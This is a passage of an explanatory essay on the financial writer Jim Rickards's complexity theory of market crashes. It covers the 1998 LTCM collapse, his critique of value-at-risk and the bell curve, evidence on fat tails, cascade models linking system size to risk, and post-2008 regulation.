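# Jim Rickards on Complexity, Systemic Risk and AI in Financial Markets

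## The 1998 collapse of Long-Term Capital Management and what Rickards concluded from it

James Rickards is an American lawyer and financial writer who argues that banks and regulators misunderstand how markets crash. He holds that the financial system is a complex system, meaning one whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts, and that its size determines how bad a crash can get. In *MoneyGPT* (2024) he applies this theory to artificial intelligence, warning that AI trading could turn a fall into a collapse as selling sets off more selling. He traces the theory to the near-failure in 1998 of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund in Greenwich, Connecticut, where he was general counsel.

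He later moved into security work. Rickards (2009), in *The Risks of Financial Modeling*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, described his job at the consulting firm Omnis as analysing capital markets for military, intelligence and diplomatic agencies. According to the Carnegie Council's page *James G. Rickards*, he facilitated the Pentagon's first financial war games. His books include *Currency Wars* (2011) and *The Road to Ruin* (2016), and the publisher's page for his *MoneyGPT* lists him as editor of a financial newsletter, *Strategic Intelligence*. Addison Wiggin (2025), in *The Truth About Black Swan Events*, reprinted an essay in which Rickards explains how LTCM led him to his theory. In a postscript, Wiggin recalls signing him up for the newsletter publisher Agora Financial and links to his latest offering. Rickards sells advice based on these warnings, which does not make them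 wrong but is a good reason to check his story against other people's.

### How the fund made and lost its money

A hedge fund is a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people, exempt from most of the disclosure rules and borrowing limits that apply to mutual funds. John Meriwether, who had led a celebrated group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, opened LTCM in February 1994. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who later won the Nobel prize in economics.

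The typical trade was a bet that two prices would converge. Meriwether's traders had used a simple version at Salomon. The newest US government bonds cost a little more than slightly older ones because they are easier to sell quickly. A trader borrows the more expensive bond and sells it (a short sale), buys the cheaper one, and waits. Once the first bond is no longer the newest, the gap should close and the trader keeps the difference. A general rise or fall in interest rates does little harm, since it moves both bonds about equally. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed several LTCM partners for a 2006 book, notes in its chapter *Arbitrage* that the gap between such bonds was seldom much more than a tenth of a percentage point.

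With margins that thin, the trade is worthwhile only with borrowed money. Investing with borrowed money is called leverage, and it is usually measured as assets per dollar of the investor's own capital. LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to investors at the end of 1997, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the Treasury and three regulators, working together as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. This left the fund with $4.8 billion of capital, and it apparently did not shrink its positions to match. On 31 August 1998 it held over $125 billion in assets, more than $25 for each dollar of that capital. At 25 to 1, a net loss of 4 percent on the assets wipes out the owners' capital.

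LTCM also held derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on the price of something else, such as an interest rate or a stock index. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, put their notional value, the face amount used to calculate payments, at about $1.4 trillion. That figure overstates the amount at risk. For example, two parties who swap fixed interest for floating interest on $1 billion exchange only the difference between the two interest payments, not the $1 billion.

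This worked very well for three years. The fund returned 20 percent in 1994, more than 40 percent in each of the next two years, and 17 percent in 1997, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, a history essay for the Federal Reserve.

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts. LTCM had little money in Russia, but frightened investors around the world sold risky or hard-to-trade assets and bought the safest government bonds. LTCM had mostly bet the other way, and price gaps it expected to narrow widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone, and over the month its capital fell from $4.1 billion to $2.3 billion. Although nobody had decided to borrow more, the same $125 billion of assets were now more than fifty times the fund's capital.

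On 2 September Meriwether wrote to his investors to report the loss and ask for more money. The letter leaked almost immediately. LTCM's counterparties, the firms on the other side of its contracts, began to demand as much collateral as they could get. By late September the fund had lost almost 90 percent of the capital it had at the start of the year.

### The rescue, and who negotiated it

William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress he had feared that a sudden default by LTCM would lead more than 75 counterparties to close out their positions at once (McDonough 1998). In his account, prices would have moved sharply, and even investors who had never dealt with LTCM would have lost money. Uncertainty about how far prices would move might have stopped some credit markets from working for a day or longer. Lenders would also have pulled back, forcing further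 sales and raising the cost of borrowing for ordinary businesses. McDonough was describing systemic risk, the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads until the financial system as a whole stops working. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* noted that economists disagree about the nature of systemic risk and even about whether it exists. Because LTCM was rescued, nobody knows how far the damage would have spread. McDonough acknowledged that he might have judged the danger differently at a calmer time.

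On 22 September the New York Fed called in Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, and the Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. Two working groups concluded that banks could not lift the bond and stock positions out of the fund. A third drew up a plan for a consortium to take it over. The next morning a group led by the investor Warren Buffett made a rival offer of $250 million to buy out the owners, with $3.75 billion of new capital to follow. The offer lapsed at 12:30 that afternoon. Fleming and Liu cite reported legal issues as the reason, but Buffett believed that Meriwether and his partners did not want his terms, according to a *Fortune* article on CNN Money (1998). By evening fourteen firms had agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund. The old owners kept the other 10 percent, worth about $400 million. The consortium had its money back by the end of 1999.

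The Fed hosted the talks and encouraged a rescue, but it put in no money. "Not one penny of public money was spent or committed," McDonough testified, and the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, said the same in his testimony (Federal Reserve Board, 1998). Two of the firms at the talks declined to join the rescue. The Fed made an emergency cut in interest rates on 15 October, which helped to calm markets, but Wiggin is wrong to call the episode a Federal Reserve bailout of the banking system.

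Rickards told Congress in 2009 that he had been "principal negotiator" of the rescue. His biographies from his publisher, the Carnegie Council and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (*James Rickards*) use the same phrase, which suggests one source, probably Rickards. HuffPost's *Wall Street Vet Involved In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management Bailout Says Nothing...* also describes him as negotiating the terms as the firm's top lawyer, but the article is about an interview he gave. Other accounts don't settle whether he was the principal negotiator. McDonough recalled that the four core banks drafted the terms, argued over them and telephoned LTCM to discuss them, but he did not name the person who took the call. MacKenzie's chapter and Fleming and Liu's essay don't mention Rickards.

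Rickards may well have led the rescue talks for LTCM, since a general counsel would normally handle them. But the banks designed the deal, and a fund that might default within a day had little to bargain with, so "principal negotiator for LTCM" would be a safer description of his role.

### The seven-sigma conversation

In the essay that Wiggin reprinted, Rickards recalls that after the rescue he asked one of the partners, a trained mathematician, how all the strategies could have lost money together when they had been uncorrelated in the past. The partner shook his head and called it "a seven-standard deviation event". The standard deviation, or sigma, is the usual measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average, so a seven-sigma loss is seven standard deviations from the average.

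The partner's number is about right. LTCM had told investors to expect a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, or a little under 6 percent a month (20 divided by the square root of 12). The August loss of 44 percent was between seven and eight times that monthly figure. It was more than ten times the monthly figure implied by the fund's internal estimate of 14.5 percent a year.

Rickards looked up the odds and found that a daily event of this size should happen less than once in a billion years. Yet markets had seen extreme events in 1987, 1994 and 1998, "every four years or so" by his loose count. He accepted the partner's arithmetic and concluded that the model was wrong. This inference is sound, since a bad model explains a supposedly near-impossible event far better than incredible luck does. But it does not show which part of the model failed. The bell curve may be the wrong shape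 for market losses, as Rickards came to believe, or the partners may have put the wrong numbers into it, above all for how closely their bets would move together.

He then spent what he calls a "10-year odyssey" studying physics, network theory, applied mathematics and complexity theory, and came to regard complexity theory as the best way to manage risk and foresee collapses. He says physicists welcomed his proposals for joint research, while economists ignored them. He concedes that a fully tested theory would take decades and many researchers.

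### Flawed models or copied trades

By 2009 Rickards blamed the collapse on "fatally flawed VaR risk models", too much leverage, and the use of unregulated derivatives instead of exchange-traded ones. VaR, or value-at-risk, is an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose over a set period with a set probability, such as one day at 99 percent.

The point about derivatives is half right. More than $500 billion of LTCM's $1.4 trillion in contracts was on futures exchanges, but its private contracts did real damage in September. LTCM had sold five-year options on stock indexes, and once trading dried up, a wide range of prices for them was plausible. Banks that had bought these options and expected LTCM to fail had an incentive to choose a high price, because the fund then had to hand over more collateral. This cost LTCM around $1 billion, nearly half of the September losses that brought it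 close to failure.

Nobody disputes that LTCM would have survived with less leverage, but MacKenzie finds that explanation almost empty, like blaming a plane crash on the plane having left the ground. LTCM's leverage ratio was also ordinary for Wall Street. The GAO calculated it at 28 to 1, compared with 34 to 1 for Goldman Sachs and 30 to 1 for Merrill Lynch, though securities regulators considered the securities firms' assets less volatile.

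The President's Working Group on Financial Markets agreed with Rickards that LTCM's models underestimated the risk, and added that the fund had made much the same bet in many different markets. MacKenzie's interviews, however, show people who distrusted their own models. In five years of data, the correlations between the fund's positions were typically 0.1 or lower, where 0 means no connection and 1 means lockstep. The partners ran their analyses at about 0.3 to be safe. They also padded the volatility figures and tested the portfolio against a stock-market crash, an Italian default and a Chinese devaluation. In August 1998 the correlations jumped to around 0.7.

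LTCM had thirteen major positions. If they were equally risky, the whole portfolio would swing about 7.7 times as much as one position at a correlation of 0.3, and about 11 times as much at 0.7. A loss that looks like seven sigma at the lower correlation is about five sigma at the higher one. A five-sigma loss is still very rare on a bell curve, so higher correlations cannot fully explain it. The individual positions also moved further than the padded figures allowed.

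MacKenzie's own explanation is imitation. LTCM's profits were famous, and banks and other hedge funds sought the same trades until many of them held parts of what he calls a "superportfolio". In July 1998 Salomon's new owner closed its US arbitrage desk and quickly sold off the positions, which hurt everyone who held similar ones. After Russia's default, selling led to more selling. Managers lost their nerve, and hedge funds sold because they expected their investors to leave. VaR may have made things worse, since a trading desk that reaches its VaR limit has to sell, although the economist Philippe Jorion disputes that bank rules based on VaR had this effect in 1998. If MacKenzie is right, the trades moved together because the same kind of investors owned them, and price data from before those investors bought in would not have shown that this could happen.

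He tests this against the simpler explanation that everyone was fleeing to safety. One test uses swap spreads, the gap between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield on a government bond. A flight to safety should widen them everywhere, while forced selling by LTCM and its imitators should widen them most where those traders had bet that spreads would narrow.

| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | Average, June–July 1998 | Average, September 1998 |
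|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Narrowing | 0.41 points | 0.64 points |
| United Kingdom | Narrowing | 0.52 points | 0.92 points |
| France | Widening | 0.17 points | 0.23 points |
| Japan | Neutral | 0.34 points | 0.41 points |

The pattern fits the explanation that other people's selling sank LTCM, but the evidence has weaknesses. The prices come from JWM Partners, the firm Meriwether started after LTCM, and nobody knows exactly what the imitators held. Former LTCM partners also have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation.

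The comparison with September 2001 is harder for Rickards to explain. The attacks of 11 September set off another flight to safety, but JWM Partners, whose portfolio was broadly similar to LTCM's but much smaller and less leveraged, ended the month roughly flat. MacKenzie's interviewees guessed that the money in such trades had by then fallen to perhaps a tenth of its earlier level. Rickards's own figures show world financial assets growing from twice world output in 1993 to more than three times in 2005, so the financial system as a whole had probably not shrunk between the two shocks, although the crowd in LTCM's trades had.

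## Why Rickards rejects value-at-risk and the bell curve

Value-at-risk (VaR), the kind of model that Rickards blames for LTCM's collapse, was used all over Wall Street. J.P. Morgan developed it in the 1980s to give managers a single figure for the risk of everything their traders held. The bank later gave the method away through a unit that became the firm RiskMetrics, and its use spread quickly. Basel II, a set of international bank rules published in 2004, gave VaR a key role in determining how much capital large banks must hold to absorb losses.

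### What VaR measures and what it leaves out

VaR is a quantile, a cut-off between a chosen share of the worst outcomes and all the rest. The 99 percent one-day VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1 percent of days. The simplest way to calculate it assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, in which most outcomes lie near the average and very large deviations are almost impossible. If the average daily return is close to zero, the formula is:

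VaR = 2.33 × daily standard deviation × value of the portfolio

VaR uses 2.33 because 1 percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. For a $1 billion portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, VaR is about $23 million. Losses should exceed that on an average of 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days.

VaR does not measure how far losses can exceed it. Gregg Berman, who ran the risk business at RiskMetrics, illustrated this in a chart attached to his testimony, *The Financial Crisis, VaR, and Banking Capital* (Berman, 2009). He simulated the sale of a put option on the S&P 500, a contract under which the seller pays the buyer if the index falls. In the worst 50 of 5,000 trials, the seller lost at least 250 percent, so the 99 percent VaR was 250 percent. In the worst five, the seller lost at least 400 percent. A trader who sells such options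 earns a small, steady income until the market drops. Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, argued at the same hearing that bonuses reward this kind of trade and that VaR encourages it. He also objected to calling VaR a "maximum" loss, a word Rickards used in his own definition.

### The case Rickards put to Congress

The hearing took place on 10 September 2009, a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It was the first congressional hearing on the role of risk models in the crisis, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Subcommittee Examines the Role of Risk Modeling* (2009). Rickards told the subcommittee that VaR rests on three assumptions, all of them false.

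Rickards first disputed the efficient market hypothesis, which he described as the view that investors are rational and that prices absorb news at once, moving smoothly from one level to the next. He argued that investors follow the herd, and that prices often jump so suddenly that nobody can get out before taking a large loss.

Rickards also rejected the random walk, the assumption that past prices don't help predict future ones. In his view, investors ignore relevant news for long periods and then all react together, mainly because others are reacting. He thought this explained why calm and turbulent periods alternate and why traders can profit by following a trend.

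Rickards's last objection was to the bell curve itself. He said that studies since the early 1960s had found a "power curve" in market prices, with far more extreme events than a bell curve would predict. He cited the crashes of 1987, 1998, 2000 and 2007. If prices followed a bell curve, he said, each should happen about once in 1,000 years. He compared risk managers to medieval astronomers who kept adjusting their equations because they believed the sun went round the earth.

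He saw this mistake as a central cause of the 2008 crisis. He argued that Wall Street bought bad mortgages only because its models rated the resulting securities as low-risk, and that regulators approved so much borrowing only because they trusted the banks' models. Without VaR, in his view, bankers would have taken less risk even if the rules had allowed more.

### How much difference the tail makes

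The tail of a distribution is the part far from the average, where the extreme outcomes are. Under a power law, the chance of a fall larger than x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. If that power is −3, a fall twice as large is eight times rarer (2 × 2 × 2), whether the starting size is small or huge. On a bell curve, each equal step away from the average cuts the odds by a larger factor than the step before.

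Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculate in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, under the bell curve, a daily loss beyond three sigma should occur about once in 741 trading days, and one beyond seven sigma about once in 3.1 billion years. The larger loss is therefore about a billion times rarer. Under a power law with exponent 3, it is only about 13 times rarer, since 7/3 cubed is 12.7. The power-law column below starts from the same three-sigma rate to isolate the effect of the tail's shape.

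| Daily fall larger than | Bell curve: about once in | Power law, exponent 3: about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3 years | 3 years |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years | 14 years |
| 7 sigma | 3.1 billion years | 38 years |
| 10 sigma | 5 × 10^20 years | 110 years |
| 20 sigma | 10^86 years | 880 years |

These numbers support Rickards's argument better than his own do. On 19 October 1987 the US stock market fell 22.6 percent, which is more than 20 sigma if the daily standard deviation is 1 percent. A bell curve would produce such a fall far less often than his "once every 1,000 years", which happens to be close to the power law's estimate. His figure is closer to the bell curve's estimate for the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq index lost 80 percent over 30 months, because a slow decline is the sum of hundreds of daily moves. With a daily standard deviation of 2 to 2.5 percent, a bell curve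 would produce a decline that large between once in 500 and once in 4,000 years.

Dowd and colleagues were mocking Goldman Sachs, whose finance chief had said in August 2007 that the bank was seeing 25-sigma moves "several days in a row". They suspected incompetence, and in a footnote they dismissed the defence that real losses have fat tails (more extreme outcomes than a bell curve allows) because the odds would still be absurdly small. They were wrong about a tail like the one in the table, which would produce a 25-sigma day about once in 1,700 years. Several such days in a row would still be very hard to explain unless the bank's estimate of sigma was far too low.

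### Evidence that market returns have fat tails

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb recalls hearing two LTCM partners describe the fund's losses as a ten-sigma event. The chance of such a loss is less than 1 in 10^23 on a bell curve, but 1 in 203 on the fat-tailed curve he uses for comparison. Anyone who had given the fat-tailed curve even a one-in-ten-billion chance of being right before the losses should therefore prefer it afterwards.

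The calculation is correct, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the partners used the right curve with the wrong numbers. One fund's bad month can't rule that out, so the evidence for fat tails has to come from large numbers of price changes.

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot made that case in 1963, using cotton prices. He proposed a family of curves with a tail exponent below 2. If price changes follow such a curve, their standard deviation is infinite, so an estimate of it never converges however much data one collects, and measuring price changes in standard deviations is meaningless.

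Later data supported the fat tails but not Mandelbrot's exponent. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (1998), Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues used a record of every trade in the three main US stock markets in 1994 and 1995. They measured the price change of each of the 1,000 largest companies' shares over every five minutes, about 40 million observations in all, and divided each change by that share's standard deviation to pool the results. The frequency of moves between two and a hundred standard deviations followed a power law with an exponent of 3.1 for rises and 2.84 for falls. They also found an exponent of about 3 for the S&P 500 over 13 years and for intervals of up to two hours.

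Shares move together, so the 40 million observations carry much less information than independent ones would, and they measure five-minute changes, not daily ones. But *The Power (Law) of Indian Markets* also reports an exponent close to 3 for Indian shares and indices, and notes that earlier work on the New York Stock Exchange had found the same for periods from a day to a month.

Rickards is right that the bell curve badly underestimates extreme moves, but wrong that a power curve has fewer small events. On a standard fat-tailed curve with exponent 3 (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), about 55 percent of days fall within half a standard deviation of the average, compared with 38 percent on a bell curve with the same standard deviation. A market with fat tails is therefore unusually quiet most of the time, which makes it easy to mistake for a safe one.

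### Whether VaR needs the bell curve

Richard Bookstaber, who had managed risk at Salomon Brothers and two large hedge funds, described a way to calculate VaR that barely uses the bell curve (*Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*, 2009). A bank calculates what its current portfolio would have returned on each of the past 250 trading days and ranks the results. The 25th worst day gives the 10 percent VaR. The bell curve is used only at the end, to smooth the figures, and a bank can skip that step. Berman likewise testified that up-to-date simulations did not rely on normal distributions, though he admitted that many institutions still ran older systems that did.

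Bookstaber called VaR "a good measure of risk except when it really matters". Dropping the bell curve doesn't fix VaR, because ranking the past year's daily returns still assumes that tomorrow will resemble that year. At the 99 percent level, the estimate depends on the two or three worst days in the sample, so it doesn't account for a crash if none occurred that year.

The shape of the curve also matters less to VaR than Rickards implies. For the $1 billion portfolio, replacing the bell curve with the fat-tailed one raises the 99 percent VaR only from $23 million to $26 million. The average loss on days beyond that cut-off, which VaR does not measure, rises much more, from $27 million to $40 million. A bank could therefore adopt the power curve Rickards wants and see little change in its daily VaR.

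His other two assumptions have a looser connection to VaR. He calls normally distributed risk a corollary of efficient markets, but it doesn't follow from them. In an efficient market, prices already reflect what people know, but they can still move by any amount when something surprising happens. If important news arrives in bursts, returns will have fat tails even when every investor is rational. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the hypothesis, argued in 1965 that stock returns have fat tails. Independent price changes do have a link to the bell curve, because the sum of many small independent changes tends towards that shape, but it does so slowly when a few of the changes are enormous.

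Rickards's point that markets alternate between calm and turbulence counts against the strictest random walk, in which each day's move is an independent draw from the same distribution. But risk modellers use this pattern. Berman defended VaR on the grounds that recent market movements are usually a good guide to near-term volatility.

GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) is a family of models built on the same pattern. In the basic version, today's variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of a constant, a fraction of yesterday's squared return and a fraction of yesterday's variance. A large move therefore makes another large move more likely. Rickards described GARCH as modelling extreme events separately and adding a fat tail to the bell curve. That description better fits extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies only the tail.

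A GARCH model produces fat tails without any such addition. Suppose the daily standard deviation is 0.8 percent on nine days out of ten and 2 percent on the tenth, and that each day's return comes from a bell curve of that width. The overall standard deviation is about 1 percent. Falls of more than 5 percent come about once in six and a half years, whereas a single bell curve with that overall standard deviation would produce one in well over 10,000 years. GARCH varies the width from day to day in a similar way, and the tails of the standard model follow a power law. Rickards told the subcommittee that such methods "are all wrong because the paradigm is wrong", but GARCH leads to the curve he recommends. His complaint that it doesn't explain what causes extreme events is fairer, though a power law fitted to past prices doesn't explain them either.

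### Whether VaR caused the 2008 crisis

Taleb backed Rickards on this. He called VaR-style measurement the engine behind leverage, and argued that a number changes people's behaviour even when they know it is unreliable. He cited an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before sentencing and gave 50 percent longer sentences after a high roll. The result is suggestive, though bankers choosing how much to borrow are in a different position from judges in an experiment.

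Bookstaber disagreed, and his evidence is closer to the events. He thought VaR "was not central to this crisis" because nobody needed a model to see the danger. Banks whose business was to package and sell mortgage securities were letting unsold stock grow from a few billion dollars to thirty or forty billion. Many of the securities that caused the largest losses were not in the VaR calculation, and regulators based the capital requirements for them on credit ratings. This weakens the claim about VaR more than Rickards's broader complaint about misplaced faith in models, since the ratings also came from models.

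Rickards also blamed a 2004 rule change by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which let the largest investment banks base their capital on models such as VaR. He said it allowed them leverage of 30 to 1 or more, up from a traditional 15 to 1. But according to the GAO, Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs were already that leveraged in 1998.

Berman had an interest in defending VaR, since RiskMetrics sold risk services, but he conceded that it was for short-term decisions in working markets and that regulators should not use it to set bank capital. He said they should instead choose a disaster, such as a further 10 percent fall in house prices, and ask each bank what it would lose. Rickards also wanted VaR kept out of banks, although he was content for small hedge funds to "use voodoo". When Rickards later proposed that the government collect every hedge fund's positions and feed them into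 a matrix showing how they move together, Berman replied that this "sort of sounds like VaR".

### The move to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, has since replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its rules for trading losses. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days beyond the cut-off, the figure that rose from $27 million to $40 million in the example above. Berman had recommended this kind of average because VaR does not measure the size of the worst losses. Taleb had already told Congress that it was "equally defective", because past losses do not predict future ones. Expected shortfall does take the size of the worst losses into account, but a bank still has to estimate it from a handful of bad days.

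The United States has been slow to adopt it. Regulators first proposed their version in July 2023 and, after strong opposition, issued a new one in March 2026 that also moves from VaR to expected shortfall (Fox Rothschild, 2026). Banks would by default use a standard formula set by regulators. They could use their own models only with permission and if the models proved sound for each trading desk (Simpson Thacher, 2026). The Federal Reserve Board scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). On the proposal's timetable, the rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, so American banks would keep using VaR for this purpose until at least mid-2027.

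In June 2025 the European Commission also postponed the EU's new trading rules, to January 2027. Britain chose the same month for most of its package, but in July 2025 the Bank of England proposed waiting until January 2028 for the part covering banks' own models, which introduces expected shortfall.

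## How Rickards links the size of the financial system to the size of a crash

In his 2009 testimony, Rickards explained extreme market losses by comparing financial markets to uranium. A small amount of uranium is fairly harmless, but in a larger amount, each atom that splits can cause others to split until the whole mass explodes. He concluded that the bigger the financial system grows, the worse its crashes can be.

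### How a cascade grows

Suppose that each bank failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, counting the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

This gives 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Physicists call a system subcritical when R is below 1, because every cascade dies out. At exactly 1, the system is critical. In *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2024) explains that cascade sizes then follow a power law, so most are small but a few are enormous. Above 1, the system is supercritical. Some cascades still die out by chance, but others continue until almost nothing is left to fail.

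A larger lump of uranium has a higher R because neutrons from a splitting atom are more likely to hit another atom before escaping through the surface. But the formula has no term for size. If R is 0.9, one failure leads to ten on average whether a country has 1,000 banks or 10,000. Rickards's theory therefore depends on whether each failure in the financial system causes more failures as the system grows, as happens in uranium.

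### The sandpile and the snowflake

In 1987 the Danish physicist Per Bak and two colleagues proposed that some systems drift to the critical point by themselves, which they called self-organized criticality. Their example was a sandpile. As grains fall onto a flat surface, the pile steepens and each rolling grain dislodges more of the others. Once R passes 1, a single grain can start a landslide that flattens the pile, and the process begins again.

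Rickards prefers to explain crashes by comparing them to avalanches. In the essay that Wiggin reprinted, a snowflake lands on an unstable slope, disturbs a few others and starts an avalanche that buries a village. He blames the slope, since another snowflake would soon have done the same, and concludes that "the trigger doesn't matter". He had already applied this reasoning to the 2008 crisis in his testimony, where he argued that commercial property or emerging markets could have started it just as well as subprime mortgages.

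This is a good reason not to spend too long looking for the one event that caused a crash, but it applies only to a system at or above the critical point. In a subcritical system, the formula multiplies the initial shock, so a trigger ten times as large does ten times the damage.

Rickards's evidence that markets are critical is weak. In the Mises Wire interview *End Game for the Global Economy*, he applies a four-part test for a complex system: its participants must differ, be linked, interact and adapt their behaviour. Markets meet all four conditions, but so would a village fair, and the test doesn't measure R.

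In *O caminho para a ruína*, the Portuguese edition of *The Road to Ruin* (2016), Rickards (2017) describes research by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues on how far prices wander. After t random steps, a price is typically about t^0.5 steps from where it started, and if every step goes the same way, it is t steps away. Rickards puts the exponent for real stock markets at about 0.7 and calls this strong evidence that they are complex systems. But 0.7 can't be right for daily moves over a year. With a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, it implies an annual standard deviation of about 48 percent (250^0.7 is about 48, for 250 trading days). A random walk implies about 16 percent, which is close to what large stock indexes show.

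Bouchaud has better evidence for the idea that markets amplify small disturbances. When researchers fit models in which past price moves feed into later ones, they find a feedback of 0.8 or more, where 1 is the critical point. At 0.8, the variance of prices is five times what it would be without feedback. Most big price jumps also have no obvious connection to any news. But 0.8 is below the critical point, and feedback between price moves is different from one bank's failure causing another's. Bouchaud says the field has "many more narratives than hard empirical evidence".

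### Does ten times the size mean 10,000 times the risk?

Rickards told Congress that increasing derivatives tenfold might increase risk 10,000-fold. He argued that the system had grown enormously, with world financial assets rising from $12 trillion in 1980 to $140 trillion in 2005, and the notional value of swaps from $106 trillion in 2002 to $531 trillion in 2006.

Rickards calls the relation between scale and risk exponential, but his claim that a tenfold increase in size multiplies the risk by 10,000 fits a power law with exponent 4. In the Mises Wire interview, he says that doubling the system multiplies the risk by about 10 and quadrupling it by about 100, which fits a power law with an exponent of about 3.3. If the relation were exponential, quadrupling would multiply the risk by 1,000. The two claims are also inconsistent with each other, because with an exponent of 3.3, a tenfold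 increase in size multiplies the risk by only about 2,100.

Rickards says the multiplier depends on the slope of the power curve. That slope measures how much rarer large losses are than small ones in a given market, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the market grew. His calculation also treats a steeper slope as a sign of more risk, when it means that extreme losses are rarer.

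The cascade model gives much smaller numbers. Suppose the number of firms and the number of initial failures each year both grow tenfold while R stays the same. At the critical point, if only the size of the system limits a cascade, the average cascade grows with the square root of that size.

| State of the system | Average cascade after tenfold growth | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|
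| Well below critical | Unchanged | 10 times as many |
| Critical | 3.2 times as large | 32 times as many |
| Supercritical | 10 times as large | 100 times as many |

Even in the worst row, the exponent is only 2. The figure would reach 10,000 only if growth also raised R, and Rickards doesn't show that it does.

He also never settles what "risk" means. If it means the largest possible loss, a system ten times as big can lose at most ten times as much, although the harm to the wider economy might grow faster. The estimated increase in risk also depends heavily on how he measures scale. With an exponent of 4, the growth in swaps from 2002 to 2006 implies about 630 times the risk. The growth in credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, implies about 380,000 times the risk. The rise in leverage at large US brokerage firms, from about 20 to 26, implies less than three times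 the risk.

### Connection matters more than size

Rickards compares the financial system to a ship whose hold has three watertight sections. A hole in the hull floods only one section and the ship stays afloat, but without the bulkheads the same hole would flood the entire hold and sink the ship. He says removing the bulkheads triples the scale of the system and raises the risk of sinking from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

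The ship stays the same size throughout, though, and only how far the water can spread changes. Rickards partly concedes this when he says the financial system need not shrink as long as regulators divide it into parts with limited contact. In that case, by "scale" he means the size of the connected part, which total assets and notional values don't measure.

Connections can also protect banks. Suppose a bank has $5 of capital, has lent $20 to other banks, and would recover nothing from a borrower that failed. If it had lent all $20 to one bank, that bank's failure would ruin it. If it had lent $2 to each of ten banks, it would survive any two failures, but a third would ruin it and every similar bank that had spread its loans across the same borrowers. Economists call such a network "robust yet fragile" because it absorbs small shocks but spreads large ones.

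The history of banking doesn't clearly favour dividing the financial system into separate compartments. The United States entered the 1930s with thousands of small local banks, and about 9,000 failed in four years. Canada had a handful of large nationwide banks, none of which failed. Rickards attributes the relative calm from 1934 to 1999 to the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banks, and to limits on leverage and derivatives. But federal deposit insurance also began in 1934, and it removed most savers' reason to withdraw their money in a panic.

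Forced selling can also spread losses between firms that never lent to each other, as it did among LTCM and its imitators. Bouchaud explains that R in such a cascade depends on how similar the portfolios are and how strongly funds react to losses. Leverage strengthens this reaction. If assets fall by 1 percent, a fund with leverage of 10 to 1 has to sell about 9 percent of its original holdings to get back to that ratio. At 25 to 1, it has to sell 24 percent.

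### What Rickards wanted done, and what governments did

In 2009, Rickards asked Congress for a modern Glass-Steagall Act, leverage limits of about 8 to 1 for banks and 15 to 1 for brokers, and a requirement that all derivatives trade on exchanges backed by a clearinghouse.

A clearinghouse stands between the two sides of every trade. If a bank owes $100 on one contract and is due $100 on another with a different firm, it owes the clearinghouse nothing. Rickards thought this netting could cut gross risk by 90 percent or more, and he called it possibly the most important single step. The proposal is sensible but hard to reconcile with his ship analogy, because a clearinghouse connects every large dealer to one institution, which becomes the "single point of failure" he warned about.

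Congress went furthest on clearing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required standard swaps to go through clearinghouses. The act also restricted banks' trading on their own account but let them keep their investment banking arms. Fully separating commercial and investment banking would not have covered Lehman Brothers or Bear Stearns, because both were already pure investment banks. Governments stopped far short of what Rickards wanted on leverage. The international minimum standard still allows leverage of about 33 to 1, although the largest banks face tighter limits.

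The notional value of derivatives traded outside exchanges rose from about $670 trillion in mid-2008 to about $846 trillion in June 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements. By Rickards's fourth-power rule, this would make the system about two and a half times as risky as it was just before Lehman failed. But clearing inflates the total, because it replaces one contract between two banks with two, one between each bank and the clearinghouse. In *The Road to Ruin*, Rickards defends the use of gross positions with the example of the insurer AIG. When it was close to bankruptcy in 2008, its creditors didn't care whether its positions balanced overall. That is a good objection to relying on net figures, but AIG still owed far less than the notional value of its contracts.

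### Ice-nine

*The Road to Ruin* applies the scale theory to history. Rickards argues that medieval Europe's division into small kingdoms kept damage from spreading, and that wars became far more destructive once large, closely connected states emerged. He sees the crises of 1998 and 2008 as precursors to a bigger one.

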